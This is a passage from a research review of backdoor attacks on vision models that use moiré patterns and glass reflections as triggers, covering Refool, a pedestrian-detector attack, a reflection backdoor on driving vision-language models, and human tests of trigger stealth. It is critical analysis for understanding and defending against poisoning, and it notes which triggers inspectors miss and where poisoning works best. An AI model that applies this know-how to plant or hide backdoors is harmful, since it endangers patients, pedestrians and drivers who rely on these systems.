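The experiments used DenseNet121, a standard network, and a public collection of X-rays labeled for 14 chest diseases. The team attacked three common methods for calculating saliency maps and trained a separate model for each combination. AUROC measures diagnostic quality as the chance that the model gives a higher score to an X-ray with the disease than to one without it. It is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect model.

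| Saliency method | Where the attack sends the map | Maps moved when the trigger is present | Maps still correct without it | AUROC with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | border | 83.7% | 99.9% | 0.820 |
| Grad-CAM | anywhere else | 88.0% | 91.3% | 0.809 |
| SimpleGrad | border | 75.0% | 99.0% | 0.810 |
| SimpleGrad | anywhere else | 63.1% | 94.0% | 0.813 |
| VisualBackProp | border | 94.0% | 100.0% | 0.825 |
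| VisualBackProp | anywhere else | 99.2% | 100.0% | 0.825 |

The honest model's AUROC was 0.837 on clean X-rays and 0.818 on X-rays with the lines, so the lines lowered it by about 0.02 even without a backdoor. The backdoored models scored about the same on triggered images, between 0.809 and 0.825, and between 0.822 and 0.837 on clean ones. Someone who checked only the diagnoses would have little reason to suspect anything. But AUROC is an average over many patients and diseases, so it doesn't show that each patient gets the same diagnosis with and without the trigger.

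Comparing several kinds of saliency map wouldn't help a doctor much, because Fang and Choromanska also trained models to fool all three methods at once. In these models, the trigger moved 79.5% to 100% of the maps, depending on the method and the version of the attack, and the diagnostic scores hardly changed.

The percentages for moved maps need some caution because each depends on a threshold for how much a map must change to count as moved. The team chose these thresholds by looking at sample maps and judging when they seemed altered enough. The thresholds also vary between rows, from 0.1 to 0.35, so the table can't show which saliency method is easiest to fool. The paper also doesn't report how often the lines move the map of a model without the backdoor. This hardly matters for the border version, since a map is unlikely to jump to the edge of the picture by accident. It matters more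 for the other version, where the lines could confuse even a model without the backdoor and shift its map away from the right spot.

Moiré may not contribute much to the success of this attack. In the same paper, the team used Nashville, a popular photo filter, as the trigger for models that recognise birds, and in the best case it moved 99.9% of the maps. An attacker who controls the loss function can probably tie the backdoor to almost any visible change. Moiré adds an innocent explanation, because medical staff photograph X-rays on screens and nobody would be surprised to see faint lines.

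Fang and Choromanska didn't photograph any screens to test this. A model that has learned one drawn pattern might not respond to the bands in a real phone picture, or it might respond to them even without an attacker. In the second case, a hospital that regularly uploads phone pictures would keep getting misleading maps.

### Making a pedestrian disappear

*Moiré Backdoor Attack (MBA)* (2023), by Wei, Yu and colleagues, describes the only moiré backdoor that researchers report testing in front of a camera. The attack targets pedestrian detectors, which self-driving cars and security cameras use to find people. Unlike a classifier, a detector can find several objects in one image, and it draws a box around each one with a label and a confidence score. The attacker wants the detector to draw no box around a person whose clothing shows moiré. The attack success rate would then be the share of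 such people that the detector misses.

The team first analysed how moiré arises and simulated it on the clothing of pedestrians in existing pictures. They then used these pictures to train a backdoored detector. Finally, people wearing real clothes that produce moiré stood in front of a camera. The conference poster describes the simulation as combining the clothing's texture with the sensor's pixel grid. This is closer to Niu and colleagues' method than to the lines drawn on the X-rays, because the bands come from the interaction of two grids.

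To teach a detector to overlook someone, an attacker would normally have to change the annotations as well as the images. The obvious way is to put the pattern on a person and delete that person's box from the training data, so that the detector learns to treat people with the pattern as background. This would be the detection equivalent of a dirty label, and an inspector could notice that a clearly visible pedestrian has no box. Neither the abstract nor the poster specifies whether MBA works this way.

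According to the abstract, people in moiré-producing clothes can "effectively evade detection", and ordinary clothes don't set off the backdoor. The poster lists experiments in the digital and the physical world, a comparison of stealth with other attacks, and tests of how the results depend on the length of training and on a "proportion coefficient". Neither of them contains any figures for:

- the detectors that the team attacked
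- the share of training images that they poisoned
- the success rate on digital images
- the success rate with real clothes
- the result of the stealth comparison

The reference list includes several detectors, such as YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, but that doesn't prove the team attacked them. Without the numbers, "effectively" could mean that the detector missed the wearer in 60% of frames or in 99%. The difference matters a lot in practice because a car's software can often track a pedestrian through a few frames where the detector fails.

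The abstract mentions one control, a test of the backdoored detector on people in ordinary clothes, which shows that it can still detect people. But Niu and colleagues' results suggest that moiré can also confuse models with no backdoor. To show that the backdoor causes the missed detections, one would want to see a clean detector find the same people in the same moiré-producing clothes. If it missed them too, the clothing would hide people even from detectors with no backdoor, and the attacker wouldn't need to poison anything.

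It's also unclear how general the rule is. The poster claims that the method works with "any clothing with Moiré patterns", and it shows results for two garments. If the detector responds to moiré in general, the exact appearance of the bands no longer matters, which solves the attacker's main difficulty. But Niu and colleagues list jackets, shirts, towels and curtains among the everyday things that produce moiré, so the detector would also miss a stranger in a finely striped shirt. Either the claim that ordinary clothes don't trigger the backdoor is true only of those that produce no moiré, or the rule is narrower than the poster suggests. Testing the detector on people in various shop-bought striped shirts would settle this.

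The shirt from the earlier calculation gives a rough idea of how distance limits a physical trigger. Its bands were 40 pixels wide at three metres, and by the same formula they are at least ten pixels wide only between about 2.5 and 3.8 metres from the camera. At around 1.6 metres and closer, the sensor's red and blue sites are dense enough to record the stripes correctly, so the broad bands disappear. Much farther away, the lens blurs the stripes into an even grey. A person walking past a camera may therefore carry a usable trigger for only part of the way, and a success rate is hard to interpret without the distances at which the team measured it.

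After the camera records a frame, software often shrinks it before passing it to a detector, which can also change the moiré pattern. If a frame 1,920 pixels wide is reduced to 640, a 40-pixel band becomes about 13 pixels wide. Shrinking also samples the image a second time, so it can create new bands or remove existing ones, depending on how the software does it. An attacker who simulated the pattern at one size and with one shrinking method might find that it looks different in the victim's system. Wei and colleagues describe the irregularity of moiré as a feature of the trigger, which makes sense as camouflage, but it also means that the training pictures have to cover a lot of variation.

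There is some evidence that clothing can work as a trigger for detectors in general. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) studied a backdoor that makes people invisible to a detector when they wear an ordinary T-shirt. In tests on about 11,800 frames of real video, the attack success rate was at or near 100% in most of the videos, and the backdoor kept working despite changes in distance, angle, movement and lighting. When the attacker could only poison the data, detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which first propose regions of the image and then examine each one, resisted the attack better than single-step detectors such as YOLO. However, a T-shirt is an easier trigger than a moiré pattern, because its colours and print remain recognisable when they look smaller from farther away, whereas moiré bands can more than double in width when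 the wearer takes a small step back.

Moiré doesn't seem to have become popular as a backdoor trigger since MBA. A little-noticed moiré backdoor from 2025 or 2026 may exist, but the physical attacks on detectors that are easy to find from those years use other triggers. *Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses interactions between objects in a scene. The attack interferes with the step in which a detector discards overlapping boxes for the same object, and it can make objects appear or disappear. Its trigger occurs in front of the camera, so it doesn't depend on the spacing of the sensor's pixels.

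## How often do reflection triggers succeed?

Researchers have published many more success rates for reflection backdoors than for moiré ones, though most come from Liu and colleagues, who invented Refool. They report that their backdoored models gave the attacker's chosen answer for 75% to 92% of images with reflections. The attack clearly works in their tests, but it's less certain that it works better than older attacks or that it works as well when other researchers use it.

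### The main experiment

The team used five photograph datasets. Three contain road signs (GTSRB from Germany, BelgiumTSC from Belgium and CTSRD from China), one contains faces of public figures (PubFig), and one is a 12-class sample of ImageNet. They trained ResNet-34, a common convolutional network, on each dataset, and also trained DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, on the ImageNet sample. In every case they added reflections to 20% of the target-class images and kept the correct labels.

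| Dataset and network | Classes | Training images | Images with reflections | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy without a backdoor | Clean accuracy with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ResNet-34 | 13 | 4,772 | about 151 (3.16%) | 91.67% | 87.40% | 86.30% |
| BelgiumTSC, ResNet-34 | 11 | 3,556 | about 82 (2.31%) | 85.70% | 99.89% | 99.51% |
| CTSRD, ResNet-34 | 22 | 2,028 | about 18 (0.91%) | 91.70% | 97.11% | 95.01% |
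| PubFig, ResNet-34 | 60 | 5,181 | about 30 (0.57%) | 81.30% | 91.31% | 91.12% |
| ImageNet sample, ResNet-34 | 12 | 12,406 | about 406 (3.27%) | 82.11% | 91.78% | 90.32% |
| ImageNet sample, DenseNet-121 | 12 | 12,406 | about 406 (3.27%) | 75.16% | 93.01% | 92.63% |

Each image count is the injection rate multiplied by the training set size listed in Liu and colleagues' supplement. On CTSRD, about 18 doctored images gave the attacker control over more than 90% of test images. The ImageNet count of 406 looks odd because it would be a fifth of a class of about 2,030 images, and no class in the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet has more than 1,300 training images. The team may have used a larger release or poisoned more than a fifth of the class.

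Refool did better on road signs than on faces and objects, possibly because the team had selected all 200 reflections for their effect on ResNet-34 and German road signs. The number of poisoned images doesn't explain the difference, since the road-sign dataset CTSRD had the fewest and ImageNet the most. On the same ImageNet photographs, the success rate was seven points lower with DenseNet than with ResNet. An attacker who selected reflections separately for each target might achieve higher success rates than those in the lower rows of the table.

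Reflections can cause mistakes in a network without a backdoor, but those mistakes would be spread over several classes. With 13 classes, such a network would pick the attacker's class perhaps 8% of the time, or somewhat more often if that class is common, which is too rarely to explain a success rate of 91.67%. On GTSRB, the team also charted the backdoored network's predictions for each class of sign, and with reflections added, the predictions went to the target class.

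The success rates seem to exclude images that already belong to the target class, although Liu and colleagues' definition doesn't. About 12% of BelgiumTSC's training images belong to the target class, yet one of the older attacks scored only 0.75% on that dataset after the team removed its trigger. A working classifier could hardly produce such a low rate if the test included images from that class.

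Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.1 percentage points, which few buyers would notice. The exact sizes of these drops may not mean much, though. In the same experiment, the BadNets patch lowered accuracy on CTSRD from 97.11% to 90.00% at the same stated injection rate of 0.91%. It's hard to see how 18 pictures could do that much damage. More likely, accuracy varies a good deal between training runs. The table gives only one figure for each attack, with no indication of the spread.

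### Large signs and small datasets

These datasets are small by the standards of the field. The team also removed every road sign photograph less than 100 pixels high or wide, presumably because reflections are hard to see in smaller images. The full GTSRB training set, which Wu and colleagues use in BackdoorBench, has 39,209 images in 43 classes, while the Refool version has 12% as many images in 13 classes. Signs that fill 100 pixels are mostly close to the camera, and a car needs to recognise a sign from much further away. The results therefore provide little evidence about small, distant signs.

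The smaller training set also seems to have produced a weaker classifier. Without a backdoor, Liu and colleagues' network got 87.40% of clean GTSRB images right, while a normally trained network in BackdoorBench got 98.11% right on all 43 classes. This could help the attacker, because a reflection is a more useful clue when the network is worse at recognizing the signs themselves. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Refool still succeeded 85.70% of the time on BelgiumTSC, where the clean network was almost perfect.

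### What changes the success rate

Liu and colleagues varied the in-class rate, the share of the target class that is poisoned, from zero to 80% on GTSRB in steps of ten points. The success rate climbed until they had poisoned about 40% of the class, or 300 images, and then levelled off. Refool already reached 91.67% at an in-class rate of 20%, so an attacker who wants to avoid attention would probably stop there.

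Clean accuracy barely changed even when 80% of the target-class images had reflections. At that rate, around 150 target-class images in GTSRB still have no reflection, which was apparently enough for the network to learn what the class looks like without one. Turner and colleagues found that a network completely failed to recognize clean images of a class when every training image in it carried the trigger.

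The type of reflection made a modest difference. In models that used only one type, sharp reflections succeeded 87.30% of the time, ghosted ones 90.33% and blurred ones 90.46%. Mixing all three gave 91.67%. The mixture also had the smallest effect on clean accuracy, which was 86.30%, compared with 83.59% for sharp reflections alone. These gaps are small enough that repeated training runs might change the order.

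The result for blurred reflections shows that a network can learn the trigger without crisp outlines or doubled edges. It might use the pale, uneven brightening that all three types share, or it might learn a different clue from each type.

The choice of target class hardly affected the attack but did affect how easily someone might detect it. Across the five GTSRB classes that the team tried as targets, the success rate stayed between 87.98% and 91.81%. Clean accuracy was another matter:

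| Target class | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy (87.40% without a backdoor) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.67% | 86.30% |
| 1 | 87.98% | 81.75% |
| 2 | 89.74% | 85.48% |
| 3 | 90.83% | 85.75% |
| 4 | 91.81% | 81.29% |

The main experiment used class 0, which had the smallest drop in accuracy of the five classes. With class 4, accuracy fell by six points, about twice the 3% limit that Liu and colleagues give for their main results. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might well question a drop of that size.

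These percentages are all averages over faint and obvious reflections, because the software picks the intensity at random. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the blended trigger at one opacity and tested them at another. Stronger overlays usually set off the backdoor, while weaker ones did so less often. If reflections behave the same way, the faint ones that an inspector is most likely to miss will fail more often than the average suggests.

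### Did the older attacks get a fair test?

Refool beat three older attacks on every dataset, often by a wide margin.

| Dataset | BadNets patch | CL | SIG | Refool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 24.12% | 78.03% | 73.26% | 91.67% |
| BelgiumTSC | 11.40% | 46.25% | 51.89% | 85.70% |
| CTSRD | 25.24% | 63.63% | 57.39% | 91.70% |
| PubFig | 42.86% | 78.67% | 69.01% | 81.30% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 15.77% | 55.38% | 63.84% | 82.11% |
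| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 20.14% | 67.43% | 68.00% | 75.16% |

The scores for the BadNets patch are the strangest in the table. Gu and colleagues got above 90% with stickers on road signs in their original experiments, and Abbasi and colleagues say the patch can achieve near-perfect success. BackdoorBench shows the patch's success rates only in charts, but *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), which shares three authors with BackdoorBench, reports 93.44% before any defence. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) reports 100% on CIFAR-10 with 300 poisoned images, and 99.5% on GTSRB after poisoning 0.5% of the training set. Liu and colleagues used more than six times that injection rate in their GTSRB test, yet the patch succeeded only 24.12% of the time.

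The most likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues ran the patch with correct labels. They list BadNets among the attacks that change labels, but the caption of their results table describes poisoning 20% of the images in the target class and gives one injection rate for all four attacks. Only a clean-label attack fits that description. Their supplement doesn't settle the question, because it gives detailed settings for CL and SIG but none for BadNets. The scores resemble the weak results that Turner and colleagues got from a plain patch with correct labels.

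The size of the images could also have made the patch less effective. A three-by-three-pixel square covers 0.9% of a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image but only 0.02% of a 224-by-224 road sign image. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses* found the usual BadNets trigger too weak at that resolution on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It used a more visible Firefox logo instead and reached a 98.3% success rate with 1% of the training set poisoned. Liu and colleagues also cropped and rotated their images of road signs and faces at random, and random cropping can make a corner patch useless.

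SIG is a fairer comparison because, like Refool, it leaves labels correct and covers the whole image, but it has also scored higher in other work. *Trap and Replace* (2022) reports 87.51% for SIG on GTSRB and 86.00% on ImageNet-12, a 12-class version of ImageNet. Liu and colleagues measured 73.26% on GTSRB and 63.84% on their own 12 classes. The higher figures show that SIG's low scores in Refool's table aren't typical, but they don't prove that SIG is as good as Refool, because the datasets and settings may differ.

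Some of SIG's best results are less impressive than they look. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports a 98.27% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training set poisoned. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, and a clean-label attack poisons only images from the target class, so every training image in that class was poisoned. Clean accuracy in that test was 84.48%, compared with 93.65% for a normally trained network of the same design in BackdoorBench. A loss of nine points is roughly what one would expect if the network failed to recognise almost all images in that class without the stripes.

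Even if we take the table at face value, Refool's lead isn't large everywhere. Refool is less than three points ahead of CL on PubFig and seven points ahead of SIG with DenseNet. Its lead is biggest on the Belgian and Chinese road signs.

### One rule or 200 pictures?

The networks probably did not just memorise particular reflections, even though the test reflections came from the same 200 as the training reflections. The GTSRB result already made memorisation unlikely, and the CTSRD result makes it much less likely still. The attacker poisoned about 18 CTSRD images, so the network trained on at most about 18 of the 200 reflections. If the trigger had worked only with those, the success rate across all 200 would have been around 9%, but the reported rate was 91.70%. This assumes that the software added each reflection once, before training began, as in the published procedure. If it had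 instead drawn a new reflection every time an image came up, the network would have trained on all 200.

Liu and colleagues report no tests with the thousands of candidates their search did not select, so the experiment does not show how far the rule extends beyond the selected set.

### What other teams found

*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses* comes closest to an independent check. In its tests, Refool needed 2% of the training set to be poisoned to achieve more than a trivial success rate, while most other attacks in the paper used 150 images, or 0.3% of CIFAR-10. If the Refool test also used CIFAR-10, like most of the paper's experiments, 2% would be 1,000 images, or a fifth of the target class. That would match the in-class rate in Liu and colleagues' main experiment, so the two findings wouldn't contradict each other.

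The results differ on which attack is more efficient. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses*, CL reached a 99.6% success rate with 300 images, far fewer than Refool apparently needed. But in Liu and colleagues' tests on GTSRB, Refool beat CL at every injection rate. Image size may explain the difference. In a 32-pixel photograph, a patch is relatively large, while a reflection retains little recognisable structure.

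The two main benchmarks are less help here than their lists of attacks suggest. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes the reflection backdoor among eight attacks in a common test platform. It assumes an attacker who trains the model and then distributes it, and its training objective directly rewards the model for giving the target class on triggered inputs. This makes the attacker's job much easier than in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where the attacker only supplied correctly labelled pictures. TrojanVision, the image-processing part of the platform, also uses the same reflection in every poisoned image. A high score under those conditions would show that a network can learn a reflection as a trigger, which is a much weaker claim than Refool's.

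BackdoorBench implements 16 attacks, including Refool, but Wu and colleagues evaluated only 12 and don't list them in their paper. Their discussion of the results names ten, so the other two could be any of the six remaining attacks, and Refool is one of those six. The 11,492 evaluations may therefore not have included Refool, and it would be a mistake to cite them as a replication.

Some recent work leaves Refool out. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests a defence against ten attacks, none of which uses reflections. Four of the ten are clean-label attacks: SIG, CL and the newer Narcissus and PCBA.

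### Reflections and vision-language models

The networks in Refool's experiments choose one label from a short list, whereas a vision-language model takes images and a question and writes an answer. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, a separate team, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), tried a reflection backdoor on two small models of this kind. They used Qwen2-VL, with 2 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and LLaMA-Adapter, with 7 billion. Both process images with a vision transformer, a newer design than the convolutional networks that Refool attacked.

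The models answered questions about driving scenes from the DriveLM dataset, which has six camera views for each scene. The attacker added reflections of a person, bicycle, car, motorbike, bus or bird to the front view. To delay the model's answers, which a car needs quickly, the attacker put irrelevant text in front of the training answers, either a funny story or a notice to update the model. The attack succeeded if the model produced this text when the image contained a reflection. These results are easier to interpret than those for classifiers, because an ordinary error would not make a driving assistant produce such text.

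With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded much less often than Refool:

| Model | Added text | Lowest and highest success over six objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | story | 0.00% to 21.53% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | update notice | 12.28% to 45.79% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA-Adapter | story | 13.37% to 28.05% | 21.0% |
| LLaMA-Adapter | update notice | 21.65% to 42.91% | 33.9% |

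These results are weak considering that the attacker poisoned at least three times the share of the training set that Refool did and could change the answers. Some of the difference may come from the reflections, which Liu, Wang and colleagues chose at random from the six categories without searching for effective ones. The trigger also appeared in only one of six pictures. But the output mattered too, since Qwen2-VL produced the update notice about six times as often as the story with the same kinds of reflection. The model evidently could detect the reflections when the output was the update notice, so the trigger alone can't explain its low score with the story.

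In tests on LLaMA-Adapter, the attack succeeded much more often when the attacker poisoned more of the images. With bicycle reflections, the success rate rose from 2.87% at 5% poisoning to 62.71% at 15% and 70.92% at 20%. With car reflections, it rose from 0.68% to 50.81% and 61.15% at the same poisoning rates. The published table gives identical values for both kinds of added text at these three rates, though not at 10%. Two separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce six identical pairs of results, so the team may have run only one of them or copied the numbers by mistake. The upward trend is plausible, but the exact figures need checking.

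The delay was moderate. With motorbike reflections and the story, LLaMA-Adapter's average answer grew from 176.7 words to 228.8. The backdoor worked on 28% of those inputs, so if the other answers stayed the same length, each successful trigger added an average of about 186 words, roughly doubling the answer. But even a 177-word answer takes too long for a decision about braking, and a real car would presumably need a system that doesn't wait for one.

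Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained LLaMA-Adapter with reflections of one kind of object and tested it with reflections of others, which the Refool experiments did not do. A backdoor trained on bicycles worked well with motorbikes, and vice versa, but success was much lower when the two objects had little in common. They conclude that the model learned a somewhat general link between an unusual reflection and a long answer. The large drop between dissimilar objects suggests that the model also responds to what the reflection shows.

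Moving the trigger to another camera mattered less. A model trained with reflections in the front view responded to 43.11% of them there and to 37.26% when they appeared in the rear view, but training on the rear view and testing on the front gave a very low success rate. An attacker who can poison only one camera's pictures would therefore do best with the front camera, where a reflection could also plausibly come from the windscreen.

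## Are these triggers harder to see in an image than patches?

In a test using road signs with and without triggers, people who had been told what to look for caught nearly all the reflections, about as reliably as they caught patches. Reflections and moiré bands do have qualities that should help them pass unnoticed, and Liu and colleagues present Refool as stealthier than earlier attacks, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether people would notice these triggers without a warning.

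### The argument from naturalness

A pasted patch has an abrupt colour change at its border and covers part of the picture with something that clearly wasn't in the scene. It also looks the same every time. Someone scrolling through a training set might ignore one yellow square, but would probably be suspicious by the fifth. Many patch attacks also rely on false labels, which are another sign of tampering.

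Unlike a patch, a reflection spreads over the picture, and people are used to seeing reflections in photographs taken through glass. Liu and colleagues compare their trigger with six earlier ones, which they criticize variously for false labels, obvious patterns, "unpleasant blending" and "suspicious stripes". They also argue that varying the reflection from image to image makes the attack stealthier. Liu, Wang and colleagues, who attack driving assistants, expect a faint reflection to blend in because glass, metal and water constantly produce reflections on the road. They keep the intensity between 0.1 and 0.3. In the abstract of *Moiré Backdoor Attack (MBA)*, Wei and colleagues likewise describe moiré as a common physical phenomenon.

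Parts of this argument are weaker than they sound. Only one of Refool's three kinds of reflection, the blurred kind, lacks crisp edges. Reflections can also contain foreign objects, since the attacker takes them from unrelated photographs, and a cat floating over a stop sign would look unusual. Correct labels come from the clean-label design, which a patch attack can also use.

### Noticing a trigger and suspecting it

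To catch a trigger, an inspector has to notice it and conclude that somebody put it there on purpose. A yellow square on a stop sign is easy to notice and looks deliberate. Very faint noise goes unnoticed. A reflection may be clearly visible, but it is meant to look like an ordinary part of the photo, so the inspector doesn't suspect it.

*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) describes an attack whose trigger is meant to be visible without looking suspicious. Image-editing software adds an ordinary object to each picture, such as a harness on a dog. To test how suspicious the result looks, the researchers mixed ten edited pictures with ten genuine photographs of dogs in harnesses. They explained the attack to 40 people and asked them which pictures contained the trigger. The answers were wrong 51.3% of the time, about the same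 as guessing. The harnesses were easy to see, but people couldn't use them to identify the edited pictures because the clean ones had harnesses too.

The same study tested a blended trigger, and people misjudged only 1.9% of those pictures. The comparison is uneven because the clean pictures in that set had no overlay, so anyone who saw a second image showing through could answer "triggered". People would presumably have done much better with the edited harnesses if the dogs in the clean pictures had worn nothing.

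A fair test of a reflection trigger would follow the harness design and mix Refool's images with photographs taken through real glass. People could then succeed only by recognising that a reflection was fake. No test of this kind appears to have been published for reflections or moiré.

Whether a visible trigger looks innocent also depends on the picture around it. In the harness study, a red flower could be added to photographs of animals and vehicles, but it looked unrealistic in some of the vehicle pictures. A reflection likewise makes sense in a photograph taken through a windscreen or a shop window, but less sense in a close-up of a sign taken by someone standing in the street. Faint bands are normal in a phone picture of an X-ray on a monitor, but they would be odd in a file exported straight from the scanner.

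### What image distances measure

Liu and colleagues support their claim mainly with numbers that describe how far a triggered image differs from the original. The simplest is the mean squared error (MSE), which squares the change in each pixel value and takes the average. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same information in decibels, with higher values for smaller changes:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

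Here $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the values of pixel $i$ before and after, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and $n$ is the number of values. Structural similarity (SSIM) is meant to match human judgement more closely. It compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of detail in the two pictures, one small window at a time.

Liu and colleagues report an average MSE of 75.30 for Refool, 201.55 for SIG and 273.73 for CL across 500 randomly chosen images from CTSRD, the Chinese road-sign dataset. They conclude that Refool is the stealthiest of the three. The comparison doesn't include a plain patch, so it can't show that reflections are harder to see than patches.

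CL does contain a patch, but its score comes mostly from the adversarial noise. The noise can change each pixel by up to 16 levels, so it can add up to 16² = 256 to the MSE. A single three-by-three square in a 224-by-224 image adds at most about 12, even if it turns black pixels white. At test time the trigger is the patch alone, so a CL image would have a much smaller distance than the one in the table.

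A plain patch could easily have scored better than Refool on this measure. The following figures come from applying the two formulas to a few simple changes in a 224-by-224 image.

| Change | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| A 3×3 patch that changes each pixel by 150 | 4 | 42.1 dB |
| A 10×10 patch that changes each pixel by 150 | 45 | 31.6 dB |
| The whole image 9 levels brighter | 81 | 29.0 dB |
| A 24×24 patch that changes each pixel by 150 | 258 | 24.0 dB |

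Both of the larger patches are easy to see, yet one scores better than Refool and the other scores worse. Brightening an image by nine levels scores worse than adding the 10×10 patch, though few people would notice the change without the original next to it. MSE adds up the squared changes regardless of whether they are spread thinly over the picture or concentrated in one corner, whereas people readily notice a small area of high contrast.

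Moiré would do very badly on this measure. In the striped-shirt example from the earlier explanation of aliasing, the red and blue values swing up to 100 levels either side of the average, while green hardly changes. The MSE over the fabric, compared with the same shirt in an even grey, is about 3,300. If the shirt fills a tenth of the picture, the MSE for the whole image is about 330, higher than for any attack in Liu and colleagues' table. Yet people see bands like these on television and in holiday photos without suspecting an attack.

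### Figures that don't fit together

The distances are also in some doubt. In a separate experiment on all 4,772 GTSRB training images, Liu and colleagues measured each kind of reflection with all three scores. PSNR can be calculated from MSE, so the last column shows what the PSNR should have been.

| Reflection | SSIM | Published MSE | Published PSNR | PSNR calculated from the MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
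| Sharp | 0.883 | 62.11 | 26.68 dB | 30.2 dB |
| Blurred | 0.896 | 60.54 | 27.45 dB | 30.3 dB |
| Ghosted | 0.786 | 95.87 | 23.01 dB | 28.3 dB |
| Mixture | 0.828 | 73.44 | 24.98 dB | 29.5 dB |

Averaging over many images can't explain the gap, because the mean of the per-image PSNRs would be at least as high as the PSNR of the average MSE, and the published figures are lower. Using a maximum pixel value below 255 would lower the PSNR, but by the same amount in all four rows. The gaps range from 2.9 to 5.3 decibels, so a lower maximum probably isn't the whole explanation.

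The discrepancy matters because, if the PSNR column is correct, Refool changes an image about as much as SIG does. Refool's PSNR of 24.98 corresponds to an MSE of about 207, and SIG's published MSE is 201.55. The SIG figure is close to the expected value, since a sine wave with an amplitude of 20 has a mean square of 20²/2 = 200.

The published MSE of 62 for sharp reflections is also hard to reconcile with Refool's formula. If the reflected photograph were an even mid-grey of 128 and the software drew intensities evenly from the published range of 0.05 to 0.4, the average MSE would be about 1,000. For an MSE of 62, the reflected photograph's typical pixel value would have to be around 32, which is nearly black. The software therefore probably blends the images more gently than the formula implies, and following the paper literally would produce much more visible triggers than those Liu and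 colleagues measured.

The ranking of the reflections is at least plausible. Blurred reflections change the image least on all three scores and ghosted ones change it most, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the doubled outlines. Blurred reflections also succeeded almost as often as the mixture, so an attacker who wants stealth could use them alone with little loss of success.

### What people noticed

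The first direct comparison of reflections and patches comes from Nguyen and Tran (2021), who proposed a rival attack in *WaNet*. Their trigger slightly warps the image without adding anything to it. They argue that people are very good at spotting something that doesn't belong in an image but poor at recognising small geometric distortions. On this view, a reflection is noticeable for the same reason as a patch, which is that both add content to the image.

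The test used 25 road-sign images picked at random from GTSRB and a triggered copy of each for every attack. For each attack, 40 people judged whether each of the 50 images was an original or a triggered copy, which produced 2,000 answers. They had first learned how the attack worked and what its images looked like. The fooling rate is the share of wrong answers, and guessing would give 50%.

*BppAttack* (2022) reports a second test with the same design, again with 25 GTSRB images and 40 people trained in the attacks. The trigger introduced in that paper reduces the number of colours in the image. The two tests together give the following fooling rates:

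| Trigger | Triggered images passed as clean (*WaNet* test) | Clean images taken for triggered (*WaNet* test) | All images (*WaNet* test) | Triggered images passed as clean (*BppAttack* test) | Clean images taken for triggered (*BppAttack* test) | All images (*BppAttack* test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 4.2% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| Blended image | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 7.2% | 4.7% |
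| SIG | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Refool | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% | 5.2% | 14.5% | 9.8% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% | 42.0% | 21.8% | 30.9% |
| BppAttack | not tested | not tested | not tested | 50.7% | 48.1% | 49.4% |

In Nguyen and Tran's test, people missed 2.3% of the reflections and 8.7% of the patches, so the reflections were easier to catch. The order reversed in the later test, where people missed 5.2% of the reflections and 4.2% of the patches. Neither difference is very reliable. With 25 triggered images for each attack, a single participant who called everything clean would raise the miss rate by 2.5 percentage points, and three such participants could account for the larger gap. In both tests, people caught at least 91% of the triggered images with either kind of trigger.

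The more consistent difference is that people wrongly flagged more clean images after learning about reflections, 13.1% in the first test and 14.5% in the second. With patches, they flagged about 6% both times. Photographs of road signs contain glare, haze and uneven light, which someone looking for reflections can easily mistake for a trigger. These false alarms are also why Refool's error rate over all images is as high as the patch's in the first test and nearly twice as high in the second.

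Psychologists use a measure called $d'$ to separate how well people can tell two kinds of image apart from how readily they report a trigger. It converts the rates of correct detections and false alarms to positions on a bell curve, then subtracts the second from the first. A person who only guesses scores 0. For the pooled answers, $d'$ is 2.9 for patches and 3.1 for reflections in Nguyen and Tran's test, and 3.3 for patches and 2.7 for reflections in the later one. So neither trigger was consistently harder to tell apart from clean images.

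### How far these tests go

The inspectors had several advantages that people who check real training data lack. They knew that an attack had taken place and what it looked like, and half of their images were triggered. The set also contained the original of every triggered image, so a careful inspector could look for pairs and compare them.

The reflections may also have looked less natural than they would in ordinary photographs. GTSRB images range from 32×32 to 250×250 pixels, and Nguyen and Tran shrank them all to 32×32 for their networks. They don't report the size at which people saw the pictures in the human test, or how intense the reflections were. Liu and colleagues used only larger photographs of signs. The trigger relies on people taking it for an ordinary reflection, but in a tiny picture a reflected street may become a pale smear that nobody would recognise as one.

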